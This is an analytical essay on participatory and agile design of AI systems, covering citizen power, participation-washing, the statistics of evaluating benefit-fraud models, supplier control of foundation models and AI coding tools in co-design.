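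The best example of design that continued during use comes from two emergency departments that helped to design electronic whiteboards for tracking patients. The vendor, Imatis, kept developing the boards while staff worked with them. After eight or nine months, the clinicians felt they had a better overview than with the old dry-erase boards, but they had not yet seen improvements for patients. This test was longer and more ordinary than the stroke unit's, but it relies on the staff's own impressions and, again, no patients helped with the design.

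The contracts have proved harder to change. In *Effektdrevet it-udvikling*, a set of slides for Danish project managers, Simonsen (2018) reports many projects but none with the new type of contract. In *Effects-Driven IT Improvement*, Simonsen and Hertzum (2022) applied the approach to systems already in operation, where local staff set a goal, make a change and see whether it works. They warn that such efforts can't count on support from top management. Working this way makes it easier for a single ward to begin, but the same people as before still make the larger decisions, such as which system to buy.

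### Carrying the loop over to AI

AI gives designers another reason to continue after launch. A model's predictions can get worse when the world changes, a problem known as concept drift. If a new bus line opens near the imaginary clinic, patients from one district may start arriving on time while the model still expects them to be absent. The five-phase lifecycle that Mushkani and colleagues propose therefore involves citizens before, during and after launch:

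| Phase | What citizens would do with developers and specialists |
|---|---|
| Co-framing | Define the problem, list the risks and plan who takes part |
| Co-design | Choose data sources, types of model and ideas for the interface |
| Co-implementation | Review summaries of the data and reports of the model's errors |
| Co-deployment | Test the system before acceptance, under a charter that assigns responsibility for harm |
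| Co-maintenance | Take part in regular audits and recommend updates, suspension or retirement |

The last two phases come closest to Simonsen and Hertzum's view. During co-deployment, the partners ask how long the model should be considered valid and what would make them withdraw or redesign it. People would also have a way to contest the system's outputs. During co-maintenance, the partners ask who pays for the audits, how to renew people's consent when the system gains a new function, and how to preserve what the group has learned when members leave. The stroke unit's clinicians never had to face these questions because their system ran for only five days.

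Mushkani and colleagues go further than the Danish researchers in involving citizens, but they are vague about citizens' power in the co-maintenance phase, where it would matter most. They want communities to have a veto, yet in this phase citizen assemblies or standing committees "may recommend" that an organisation suspend a system, which gives them no more influence than Amsterdam's participation council already had.

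The proposal rests on a review of 76 sources and on the Montreal workshops, which included no lay citizens. Participants thought the approach feasible within ordinary budgets if roles and incentives were clear from the start, though one said monthly meetings would work only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Mushkani and colleagues state that the lifecycle is conceptual and identify no project that has followed it, although some passages read as if one had, with community feedback on a model's mistakes leading to the collection of more data. The lifecycle's feasibility, cost and effect on a system's performance are untested, and the researchers call for long field trials with marginalised groups in several countries or regions.

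Such a trial would also have to deal with models that the organisation did not build. The stroke unit's nurses got their panel within the week because CSC controlled the software and had designed it for easy reconfiguration. A clinic that rents a general-purpose model does not control the model itself. Mushkani and colleagues list the use of ready-trained components as a question for the co-design phase and leave each project to answer it.

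## The view that goals and power matter more than the design method

Real-use trials worked at the stroke unit partly because the region, the vendor and the clinicians had compatible goals. Bødker and Kyng, who both worked on the Utopia project, are more concerned with people whose interests conflict with those of a powerful organisation. They argue that participatory design kept the wrong part of its early practice. Mock-ups and prototypes spread widely, but the alliance with strong unions, and the aim of workplace democracy behind it, largely disappeared.

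Part of their explanation is that unions lost strength. Utopia also never produced a system that unions could press newspapers to buy, so the unions came to treat computers as routine business, like wages and working hours. The project was a major failure for the graphic workers but a success for the researchers, who had developed design methods they could publish in international journals.

### Complaints and remedies

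The result, according to Bødker and Kyng, is a field that makes products users like but rarely changes what those users can do or aim for. They make four complaints:

- **Here and now.** Researchers run workshops, write papers and move on, with little thought for what happens to the system or the group afterwards.
- **Low technical ambition.** Projects take existing technology for granted. A local organic food community grew to about 900 members, but groups like it easily come to depend on Facebook.
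- **Avoidance of conflict.** Researchers prefer to work with agreeable communities on causes that hardly anyone opposes.
- **Politics reduced to ethics.** Researchers ask whether they treat participants fairly during a project, and neglect who gains or loses from the result.

A city designing a fraud model could meet this ethical standard by paying benefit claimants for their time, listening politely and respecting their privacy. It could still use the finished model to delay their payments.

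Bødker and Kyng propose five core remedies. Researchers should work where people face dramatic and possibly harmful changes, and those people should become partners who drive the project. The researchers should be activists as well as academics. Researchers and partners should together pursue a vision of large and lasting change and seek democratic control over the resulting technology.

Six supporting remedies are more practical: high technical ambitions, working prototypes, alliances with other organisations, plans for growth, attention to whether projects succeed for users, and action research, in which researchers try to bring about a change while they study it. The call for working prototypes shows that Bødker and Kyng do not object to repeated revision. Because a mock-up never becomes part of anyone's work, they want people to use prototypes in daily life for long periods.

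One of Bødker and Kyng's examples is 4S, a Danish foundation that began in 2013 to govern open-source software for treating patients remotely. Its board consists mainly of public health managers. Health workers and, to a smaller degree, patient organisations take part through separate forums. A private company has used the open code to develop closed versions with extra features. Bødker and Kyng admit that none of their examples is perfect and that their programme needs much more practical experience, so it has only modestly more experience behind it than the 2021 proposal for agile participatory design.

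### A ladder of participation

The argument about power is much older than participatory AI. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) defined participation as citizen power and ranked eight forms of it by how much citizens could determine the outcome. The table applies these forms to the imaginary clinic.

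| Rung | What citizens can do | An example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme themselves | A patients' organisation manages the appointment system |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote or veto officials | Patients hold most seats on the board that approves the model |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone | The clinic and a patients' organisation must agree on each release |
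| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials decide | A few chosen patients sit on an advisory board |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Patients comment on each new version |
| 3. Informing | Hear about the plans | The clinic sends out a leaflet |
| 2. Therapy | Receive help with their supposed failings | Patients who miss appointments attend a class on punctuality |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to a plan | A patient committee endorses a model it doesn't understand |

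Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. By this measure, Amsterdam's participation council stood on the fifth rung, no matter how seriously the developers took its advice. A stakeholder at a Scrum review usually stands on the fourth. Hundt and colleagues' committee would reach the seventh if the organisation honoured its votes.

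Consultation can also mislead the people who run it. Arnstein wrote that repeated surveys found poor mothers most wanted tot-lots, small playgrounds for young children. But most of the women answered without knowing their options and assumed that a small request had the best chance. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. The same thing could easily happen at a sprint review, where a team that shows patients a screen and asks for improvements will mostly get suggestions about that screen.

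Residents of Philadelphia got much further. The city had written a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The leaders threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to read it and replaced the section on participation with their own, which the city adopted word for word. The new section gave the residents' organisation five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which it used to hire its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and settled any differences with the city.

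About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities reached a significant degree of power-sharing. In all but one of them, angry residents had demanded it. Even in the cities that shared power, federal law left the final decision to the city council.

Arnstein knew that the ladder was a simplification. Neither officials nor citizens form a single bloc, and a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. The ladder also ranks people's power over a decision rather than the quality of the decision, so patients with a veto could still approve a bad model.

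### Participation washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", the use of people's involvement to make a system look more legitimate than it is. They distinguish three forms of participation. In the first, people do unpaid or poorly paid work for AI systems, often without knowing it, as when they label photographs to prove to a website that they are human. In the second, organisations consult people briefly. In the third, which is rarer, designers and communities form long partnerships that aim at justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) takes this third form to mean that communities help decide whether to build a model as well as how, and it links the three forms to Arnstein's ladder.

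Sloane and colleagues give an economic reason why consultation tends to stay brief. A software company profits by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, but good consultation has to start over in each place. A company might work closely with residents of one city for a year and then sell the system to fifty others. Shorter cycles in the first city would not help residents of the other fifty.

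Official paperwork may also contribute. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three American public systems and how communities took part in governing them. They argue that agencies record participation as things they can count and audit, such as meetings held and comments received. A demand to abandon the system has no obvious place in such records. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap".

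Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, uses a model to score families for risk when someone reports possible child maltreatment. In its published FAQ, the county states that community engagement was a priority and counts six meetings about the project. The outside stakeholders listed in an evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which the families themselves appeared as participants. In separate research, families had objected that the model treated poverty as a sign of maltreatment, but no official document recorded this objection as a contribution to the design.

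These documents are good evidence of what the county chose to write down, but weaker evidence of what its officials heard. Poor records also can't explain every failure. In Amsterdam, the participation council formally advised the city to stop using Smart Check, and this advice was clearly recorded, but the city continued with it anyway.

A backlog could filter requests in much the same way as the county's records, because a developer can estimate and finish an item like "Make the letter clearer" but not one like "Don't score us."

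### Reasons to refuse a system

Some people object to what a system does, so a version that does it better may be worse for them. The Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The city renewed the contract, and Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

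More accurate software would answer only part of Petty's objection. Detroit would still be watching its mostly Black population with a technology that whiter cities had rejected. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), most of whose authors worked at Google or DeepMind, makes a similar point about a set of group exercises for documenting datasets. The exercises can improve the data and therefore the model, but if somebody uses that model to target refugees, the refugees are worse off however well it performs.

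Birhane and colleagues also think that participation organised by companies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state uses force. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't settle the dispute in Detroit, where an elected council voted and Petty's side lost. Crime victims are also residents, and some of them may want the cameras. Communities rarely refuse a system unanimously, so somebody still has to decide whose refusal counts.

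Refusal is easier for a group that controls something the developers need. In 2018 Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build speech recognition and other tools. They then declined to share the recordings with companies, insisting that Māori should build any technology that used the data and that it should primarily benefit Māori people.

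Birhane and colleagues contrast this with Masakhane, a network of more than 400 volunteers who worked on machine translation for 39 African languages. The members run it democratically, but they share their data, so companies could profit from the work without giving much back. Detroit's residents were in a weaker position than either group because the police didn't need anything from them.

People may also refuse AI because something simpler would work better, but participatory projects seldom let them find out whether it would. Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, uses "AI Realism" for the belief that AI is inevitable and part of the natural order. The phrase adapts the critic Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that no alternative to capitalism exists. Only ten of 80 participatory AI projects involved people in setting the system's scope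 and purpose, and only three involved them throughout, according to figures Gautam cites from *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*.

Gautam would therefore have participants develop alternatives without AI before they choose. Patients might compare the clinic's predictive model with evening appointments or a free bus. They would also list the human work that each AI option requires, including labelling data and the extra effort of adapting to the machine. They could still choose AI, but with a clearer idea of what they needed it for. The proposal is at an early stage, and Gautam reports no trial of it.

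### What this means for short cycles

These arguments lead to the objection that if people have no authority over a system, agile participatory design only means they are consulted more often.

Suppose the clinic holds twelve patient meetings a year instead of two. Patients get six times as many chances to speak. But if the product owner can turn down every request, patients have no more authority than before, and they have given up ten more evenings.

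Frequent meetings could even weaken participants' position. Each time the team accepts a small change, management can cite it to critics of the whole system as evidence that the team listens. Each meeting also starts with a newer version, which makes it more awkward to ask whether the clinic should have the system at all. Gautam argues that designing an AI system together reinforces the belief that AI is necessary, even when the participants are critical of other AI. This is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than a comparison of fast and slow projects.

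The objection is weaker against a project that gives people authority. If claimants can stop a fraud model, they would much rather see it after four weeks than after two years. The objection also goes too far if it means that people without formal power never change anything important. Arnstein recounts that planners in Denver assumed poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so the planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood. This was ordinary consultation, and it changed the project's purpose. The planners presumably had little reason to resist, since they had simply misunderstood the problem.

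### The case for modest participation

The best argument for involving people even when they lack power is that many harms come from misunderstandings like the one in Denver. Data & Society (2023), an American research institute, argues that the people closest to a system's setting can help anticipate and diagnose harms. It shares much of the critics' worry about power, and it notes that companies usually ask people whether a product is easy to use and seldom whether it fits their values. *The urban right to AI* (2026) cites a medical AI project in which work with patients and clinicians identified risks of bias and improved accountability, despite limited resources. Patients who might otherwise be misdiagnosed benefit from such work even if they don't control the project.

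Users can also gain better working lives. Kyng (2010), in *Bridging the Gap Between Politics and Techniques*, defended two Danish projects that had no union partner. One designed a container booking system with staff at the shipping company Maersk. The other, iHospital, helped hospital staff coordinate surgery. An independent assessment found that iHospital's prototype led to better use of resources and a better working environment, and the researchers founded a company to sell the product. Kyng thought such projects could succeed if they benefited both staff and employers, and if a company was willing to make the system and customers were willing to buy it. Kyng warned that researchers who discussed only politics and techniques might become a shrinking group while others decided how most software got designed.

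Eight years later, Bødker and Kyng judged the same two projects much more harshly, writing that commercial interests had taken over once the prototypes became products and that the democratic ideals had been lost. The two judgments are compatible because the hospital staff gained what Clement calls functional empowerment without gaining democratic empowerment. A nurse with a calmer shift may reasonably consider that a success.

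In *Visions that change*, Huybrechts, Teli and colleagues (2020) want designers to connect big political issues with close work with a few people, rather than choose between them. They propose doing this through shared visions of the future that leave room for disagreement. In the Belgian city of Genk, two of the researchers helped to map a "slow city" of walking and cycling paths as an alternative to one built around cars. The map helped people connect a particular path with the future of the whole city. But a proposal to develop the network failed to win funding, partly because it did not link up well enough with a plan the city had already commissioned.

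### Can allied managers replace a union?

Kyng conceded in 2010 that users' gains become less certain in workplaces with conflicts and no active union. Both conditions are common in AI projects, and benefit claimants are not even employees. Hossain and Ahmed tried to address this by building Bødker and Kyng's remedies into their method, but they changed two of them.

For Bødker and Kyng, partners come from the groups that face the change. Hossain and Ahmed also include these people, or activists they trust, but their "engaged partners" are ethicists, public health experts, public-interest lawyers and social workers. These professionals can be very useful to claimants, but they would not lose rent money themselves if the model were wrong.

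Hossain and Ahmed make a larger change to alliances. Bødker and Kyng treat alliances as support for a group that already has its own partners, and their examples include agreements with hospital owners, government agencies and companies. They mention alliances with management mainly as a way some researchers seek fairer conditions for participants. Hossain and Ahmed make management the main ally and expect the alliance to help users resist harmful changes to the design.

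A manager can't do this job as a union would. A union elects its leaders, pays for its own advice and can keep opposing management when it says no. A sympathetic manager answers to the employer, and may change jobs or lose an argument with the finance department. The Örebro repair workers had both a union and a sympathetic manager, so their history doesn't show how much either would have achieved alone, but the union was the first to make the demands.

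An independent organisation doesn't have to be a union. Arnstein thought that partnerships worked best when citizens had an organised base that their leaders answered to, money to pay those leaders, and money to hire and fire their own experts. The Philadelphia residents had much of this. Kyng suggests working with interest groups, such as Denmark's national organisation for elderly people, though such groups vary widely and each would need its own strategy.

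Oakland, California, gave a privacy commission legal standing but little money. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city established the Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. The city council must consider its recommendation before approving new surveillance technology. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit later alleged that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to provide documents the commission requested. Pandey and Saxena call this a partial escape from the legibility trap, and they interpret the remaining problems as the same trap in a new place. That interpretation makes their theory hard to disprove, and a simpler one is that the commission needed staff.

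Independent groups can also fail the people they are supposed to represent. Arnstein reported that many Model Cities participants came from the upwardly mobile working class, so their agreement probably did not reflect the views of the unemployed or the young. A caseworkers' union might protect its members from a fraud model while paying less attention to claimants. An alliance with managers has the same weakness and also lacks a union's elections.

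Managers are still useful allies, especially before they sign a contract. *The urban right to AI* calls for public participation in commissioning and procurement, and for rights to audit, refuse and revise a system. A claimants' organisation with its own adviser could use those rights while the city is still choosing a supplier, and a friendly manager could make sure the organisation sees the draft contract in time.

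## Whether an AI system can be judged and changed within a short cycle

A claimants' organisation with a real vote on a fraud model still has to work out whether the new version treats people better than the old one. With ordinary software, participants can often see at the review whether a change worked, for example whether a reminder reached a patient's phone. A trained model can get every case checked at the meeting right and still be wrong about people whose cases nobody brought.

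### Why AI is harder to evaluate

In *Does AI make PD obsolete?* ("PD" is participatory design), Bratteteig and Verne (2018) asked which design decisions users can still take part in when a technology includes AI. Hossain and Ahmed summarise their answer as three challenges. First, designers can't foresee what a trained system will do, because its behaviour depends on statistical methods and training data, and they can't explain to users what they don't understand themselves. Second, the effects of a design decision appear only over time, so a group can't tell at the end of a workshop whether the decision was right. Third, some systems keep learning from the people who use them, so users may have to watch what they teach the system, which makes it less useful to them.

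Bratteteig and Verne concluded that AI challenges participatory design, but that the field's classic methods can still help with parts of the design process. Hossain and Ahmed also write that Bratteteig and Verne thought AI made participatory design obsolete, which is a misreading. Bratteteig and Verne traced all the new challenges to AI technologies changing unpredictably over time. Since nobody can evaluate such a system once and for all, they wanted participants to discuss possible futures, partly through scenarios that people can act out, in order to avoid the bad ones.

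Their actual conclusion is more of a problem for agile participatory design than the one Hossain and Ahmed argue against. If effects take time to appear, short design cycles leave little time to observe them.

### Hossain and Ahmed's replies

On foresight, Hossain and Ahmed object that Bratteteig and Verne define machine learning as the training of neural networks, models built from layers of simple calculations whose results are hard to trace. Other methods are easier to explain. Their example is k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a new benefit application by finding the most similar past applications and following the majority. If four of the five most similar cases were fraudulent, the model flags the new one, and a caseworker could explain the result by showing all five files with the names removed.

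They are right about the definition, but explaining an algorithm does not explain its effects. A claimant who understands the majority rule still can't tell how many honest people the model will flag next month, or whether most of them will be cleaners with irregular hours. That depends on which past cases the city stored and on what counts as "similar". If the model gives a lot of weight to a recent change of address, a woman who has left her partner and is staying with her sister may count as similar to people who hid a partner from the city. The simple algorithm helps afterwards, when she wants to know why the model flagged her. The reply also leaves out general-purpose models, which are neural networks.

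On slow effects, Hossain and Ahmed agree that people should discuss possible futures. They say that alliances between management, users and other stakeholders deal with the limited time a project has for evaluation. An ally in management could keep the budget and the monitoring going after the researchers leave, so that somebody is still watching when a slow effect appears. But this makes the project longer without making the effect visible sooner. If a delayed payment leads to an eviction four months later, nobody can observe the eviction at a four-week review, even if management supports the project.

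To the concern that AI systems also learn from use, they reply that most training data comes from people outside marginalised communities, so the systems are already of limited value to those communities. They conclude that community members should help make the data more diverse. This is good advice, but it doesn't address the concern, because a system that starts with diverse data can still learn the wrong things once people use it.

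A team can deal with much of this by keeping the model fixed during each cycle, storing what people enter, and deciding with the community what to use for the next round of training. Many systems already work roughly like this, since their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay the same between releases.

How a model is used can still indirectly shape the next version. If caseworkers investigate only the applicants whom this year's model flags, next year's records will contain findings only about the kinds of people this year's model flagged. The city could correct for that by also investigating a random sample of the other applicants, though it would then be investigating some people only to collect data.

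### How long an improvement takes to show

The benefit-screening tool shows how long evaluation can take. Suppose the current version wrongly flags 10% of eligible applicants, and claimants win a change they hope will reduce this to 7%. How many eligible cases does the city need under each version to tell whether the change worked?

The answer depends on how sure the city wants to be. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, the comparison will detect it four times out of five. They combine this with 5% significance, which means that if nothing has changed, the comparison will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. With *p₁* as the old rate, *p₂* as the new one and *p* as their average, the number of cases for each version is roughly

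*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. For a fall from 10% to 7%, the numerator is about 1.22 and the denominator is 0.03 squared, or 0.0009, which gives about 1,360 cases. Because the formula squares the difference, halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases.

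Suppose the city can establish the facts in 100 eligible cases every two weeks, or 200 in each of its four-week cycles.

| What the city wants to detect | Eligible cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful flags fall from 10% to 2% | About 140 for each version | About 3 weeks for each version |
| Wrongful flags fall from 10% to 7% | About 1,360 for each version | About 27 weeks for each version |
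| One version wrongly flags 10% of a group that makes up a fifth of applicants, and 7% of everyone else | About 4,060 in total | About 81 weeks |

If the city has no reliable figures for the old version, it has to measure both versions, and comparing 10% with 7% takes about a year. The disparity in the last row takes even longer to measure because only 20 of every 100 cases come from the smaller group. Complaints about discrimination often concern this kind of moderate difference between a small group and a larger one.

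A single two-week cycle provides very little evidence of whether a change to an AI system has reduced wrongful flags. With 100 eligible cases, the old version would wrongly flag about ten people and the improved version about seven, but either figure could easily vary by three through chance alone. In roughly one comparison in four, the improved version would produce at least as many wrongful flags as the old one. Claimants could therefore win the change they needed and then see figures that make it appear to have failed.

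Short cycles work well for large faults. A fall from 10% to 2% can be detected within about a month and a half, even if the city measures both versions. Some faults can be found without statistics. One run on the cleaner's case was enough to show that the model treated irregular income as suspicious.

One way to shorten the wait is to run both versions on the same past applications. This takes minutes, and it needs fewer cases because differences between applicants no longer blur the comparison. If 4% of eligible applicants are flagged only by the old version and 1% only by the new one, about 430 cases are enough. But the city must know which past applicants were eligible, including those nobody investigated. Past applications also can't show how being flagged affects someone's ability to pay rent.

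The city also does not have to wait for a statistically significant result before it acts. While it collected 1,360 eligible cases under the old version, the model would wrongly flag about 136 people. If nothing changes until somebody proves harm at 5% significance, those people bear the burden of proof. Amsterdam instead stopped Smart Check after an inconclusive analysis of bias. How long an evaluation must run therefore depends partly on whether an inconclusive result counts for or against the system, and claimants would do well to settle this before the first cycle.

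### What a team can change, and how fast

Some parts of an AI system take minutes to change and others take months. Suppose the city also offers an assistant, built on a rented general-purpose model, that answers claimants' questions. The times below are rough estimates for a small team that already has its data. They exclude legal review and purchasing.

| Part | A change claimants might want | Time to make it | Time to judge it | Who controls it |
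|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | A clearer letter | Hours or days | Days or weeks | The city |
| Prompt (the assistant's written instructions) | Stop guessing about deadlines | Minutes or hours | Hours on invented questions, weeks in use | The city, within the supplier's limits |
| Decision threshold | Flag only people with a higher risk score | Minutes | Minutes on old cases, months in use | The city |
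| Labels | Mark past cases by what investigators found | Weeks or months | Months, after retraining | The city, which holds the files |
| Objective | Look for people who have claimed too little | One decision, then months of work on data | Months or years | Politicians and senior managers |
| Weights of the city's own model | Retrain without year of birth | Hours or days | Minutes on old cases, months in use | The city or its contractor |
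| Weights of the general-purpose model | Better answers in a minority language | Months | Weeks or months after release | The supplier |

Short cycles work best for prompts. *PolicyPad* (2025) describes a shared editor in which experts write a policy for a language model, an AI model that produces text, and immediately test how the model's answers change. They start with scenarios, derive rules of thumb from them and turn these into policy statements. They then run the scenarios again and may add a statement or scenario if an answer is bad. Its designers built it over three sessions with experts, who had asked for editing and testing to be closer together. A group of claimants could plausibly repeat this process several times in an evening without a programmer. However, the group can test only the scenarios it thinks of, and a prompt can't give the model facts about local housing rules that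 neither the model nor the city's documents contain.

The decision threshold is the risk score above which the model flags an application. Adjusting it is probably the quickest way to change how the system treats claimants. Suppose the team takes old applications from 1,000 eligible people and 50 ineligible ones. At a threshold of 60, the model flags 100 of the eligible people and 40 of the ineligible. At a threshold of 70, it flags 70 of the eligible people and 32 of the ineligible. The higher threshold spares 30 people a delayed payment and lets eight more wrong claims through. A committee can debate that trade-off in one meeting, and the developers can apply the result the same afternoon. But a new threshold doesn't change how the model ranks applications, so if it scores cleaners as riskier than office workers, it will still do so.

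Changing the ranking usually means changing the labels, the answers the model learns from. At 20 minutes per file, one person would need about 670 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks, to reread 2,000 files and record what investigators found. A general-purpose model could read them much faster, but people would still have to check a sample of its labels, and neither people nor the model could recover findings that the officer never wrote down.

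A new objective takes longer still because it often needs labels that don't exist yet. A city that has spent years looking for people who claimed too much may have hardly any record of those who claimed too little. Retraining the city's own small model is fast compared with getting the data beforehand and finding out afterwards whether the new version is any better.

People also need time to understand what they are changing. *Designing AI for Online-to-Offline Safety Risks with Young Women* (Zytko and Aljasim, 2022) describes a project in which young women discussed how AI could warn them about risky meetings with strangers from apps such as Tinder. One group proposed a "cloaking device" that would hide a woman from users the AI flagged as dangerous, and a "human support network" that would alert her friends. The researchers spread this first study over four sessions to avoid rushing anyone,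 but they still needed a separate study, with mostly new participants, to build a model.

In the second study, the women designed models that they themselves could explain, using factors such as the crime rate at the meeting place, the number of people attending and reviews from other women. Their models differed so much that Zytko and Aljasim suggest a separate one for each user. A fraud department can't do that, because each claimant would choose a model that cleared them. A claimants' group would have to agree on one model, which would take still more time.

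Most participants knew little about AI, so the researchers introduced it with presentations and exercises. This left less time for the participants' own designs, and the examples may have steered them. These are early impressions from an unfinished project, but they suggest that a team could spend its first few cycles preparing people to discuss the model. A team short of time will be tempted to ask only about the interface, which people can discuss without an introduction to AI.

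### The parts a supplier controls

In the table, the claimants can have the most influence over what the city holds, and they have much less hope of changing a general-purpose model. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) note in *Participatory AI: A Democratic Approach to Human-Centered AI* that training one can cost more than a billion dollars, a barrier they think no community-based process can realistically overcome. They therefore focus on systems that people adapt or build on top of such models.

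*Participation in the age of foundation models*, by Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, reviews the ways developers have invited outsiders to shape general-purpose models (also called foundation models) and finds that most amounted to consultation. In one common training method, paid raters choose the better of two answers by the developer's standards. In a project by the AI company Anthropic, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. Anthropic kept the principles with wide agreement and dropped the more controversial ones. The participants had no say over what other data went into the model or what people used it for.

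Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. Companies have little incentive to share control, especially if the law doesn't hold them liable for what happens when others use their models. And a model meant for everyone has no particular setting, while participation works best when people can draw on what they know. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but less about whether a model should prioritize respect over clarity. The second reason seems stronger because it would still apply if a public institution or a volunteer community built the model.

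Local adaptation partly avoids this problem. Fischer (2026), in *Hybrid Human-AI Socio-Technical Environments in the Digital Age*, lists several methods. A city can let the model look up local documents before it answers, which takes little time to set up or revise. It can also fine-tune the model by training it further on local examples, or train a small add-on called an adapter without changing the original weights. Fischer describes these as limited changes that leave central control in place. Suresh and colleagues add that a fine-tuned model inherits the original's limitations, including its biases, so claimants can improve the assistant's answers about rent allowances without removing a prejudice that came from its original training.

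Fischer wants suppliers to be open about how their models work and which version is running, to let communities choose among several models, and to accept community oversight. A city can get some of this today by running an open model, one whose developer publishes the weights. The city can then decide when to replace the model, although it still can't afford to train a new one. If it rents a model instead, the supplier may replace the version that the claimants tested.

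Suresh and colleagues' remedy is to add a layer, which they call the "subfloor", between the general-purpose model and the local system. A union, patients' organisation or group of local governments would own shared data, fine-tuned models and audits for one field, such as health care. Each clinic would then build its local system, the "surface", on top. For example, patients' organisations could pool recordings of different dialects and accents to improve the software that transcribes medical appointments, and each clinic would decide with its patients whether to use it.

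One example from Suresh and colleagues concerns fraud scores for card payments. Banks prefer to evaluate these systems privately, so people whose payments they wrongly decline have few ways to show a pattern. Suresh and colleagues propose spot-checks with people from high-risk groups, a hotline, and formal reports from affected groups. An industry body would turn the results into guidance for its member companies. A sudden rise in complaints could serve as an early warning. For benefits, a hotline would probably reveal a large fault within days. It would be much worse at detecting a moderate disparity, because it counts complaints but not the people who had no trouble or didn't call.

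The shared layer could also speed up evaluation. A city that collects 100 eligible cases in two weeks needs about half a year to evaluate one version, but 14 similar cities using the same model could pool 1,400 cases in two weeks. The cities would have to agree on what counts as a wrongful flag and keep the model the same, which would leave claimants in any one city less free to change it. The pooled average could also hide poor results in one city. Suresh and colleagues present hypothetical cases, each informed by discussions with an expert in the field, so nobody yet knows whether a subfloor would allow quick changes or add another committee that claimants have to persuade.

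### What AI coding tools speed up

AI coding tools, which write software from descriptions in ordinary language, have removed much of the wait for a prototype. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people, four of whom had no design experience, to redesign the Apple or Google health app with one such tool, Figma Make. Sessions averaged 53 minutes, including an interview, a discussion of ideas and an evaluation, and people left with designs that connected their step counts to the weather or adjusted their goals when they were ill. One participant called the prompt "not very coherent" but found that the result still captured the idea.

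Speed still affected what people made. Each new version took time to generate. One participant was broadly interested in how health measurements relate to each other but settled for a single chart of steps and weather, because another prompt would have meant more waiting. Another had talked about badges, explanations and adaptive training plans but asked only for a workout tracker. The delay will probably shrink as the tools improve.

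Bhat and colleagues found that people often kept features that the AI had added, and that their chatbots all looked much the same. They warn that researchers may struggle to tell which parts of a design express the participant's wishes. A developer could likewise mistake a feature the AI added for one the community had asked for. *Exploring the Supportive Role of Artificial Intelligence in Participatory Design* (2024), a review of 14 empirical studies, reports that AI made it easier for people to take part, but could also overload them or lead them to fixate on its suggestions.

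The Figma sessions ended before anybody used the designs in daily life. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026), five blind or low-vision people built 37 phone tools over two months, in 68 rounds of work with an AI coding agent. They described what they wanted, tried the result with the phone's camera and asked for changes. Some tools met needs that no commercial product met, such as finding the right Uber or interpreting hand gestures.

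This is the best evidence that people can direct short cycles of building and real use themselves. It is weaker evidence for people without technical skills, because all five participants were comfortable with software development and one was a software engineer. They were also co-authors of the study. Even with their skills, the underlying models sometimes could not do what a tool needed. Each person was building for personal use, so none of them needed the agreement of an organization such as a fraud department.

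*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a case closer to an ordinary workplace. A primary-school teacher who needed an app to manage school trips wrote a specification, had Google AI Studio build the app in Romanian, then tested it and corrected the bugs. The tool made significant mistakes, but she managed without expert help. She was not a typical beginner, because she had just completed an online AI course and built more than 20 other things during it. She is also one of the paper's authors.

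Checking the software still takes work in all these accounts. Li and Lin, in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, divide the process into ideation, generation, debugging and review, so half of the stages come after the AI has written the code. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for medical staff without technical training, cites research showing that expert programmers who use these tools still needed their expertise, but used it to direct the AI and give it the right context. A teacher will notice if a bug makes a trip planner print the wrong list of children, but if a bug makes a benefit tool drop applications with a foreign address, nobody at the review will notice that they are missing.

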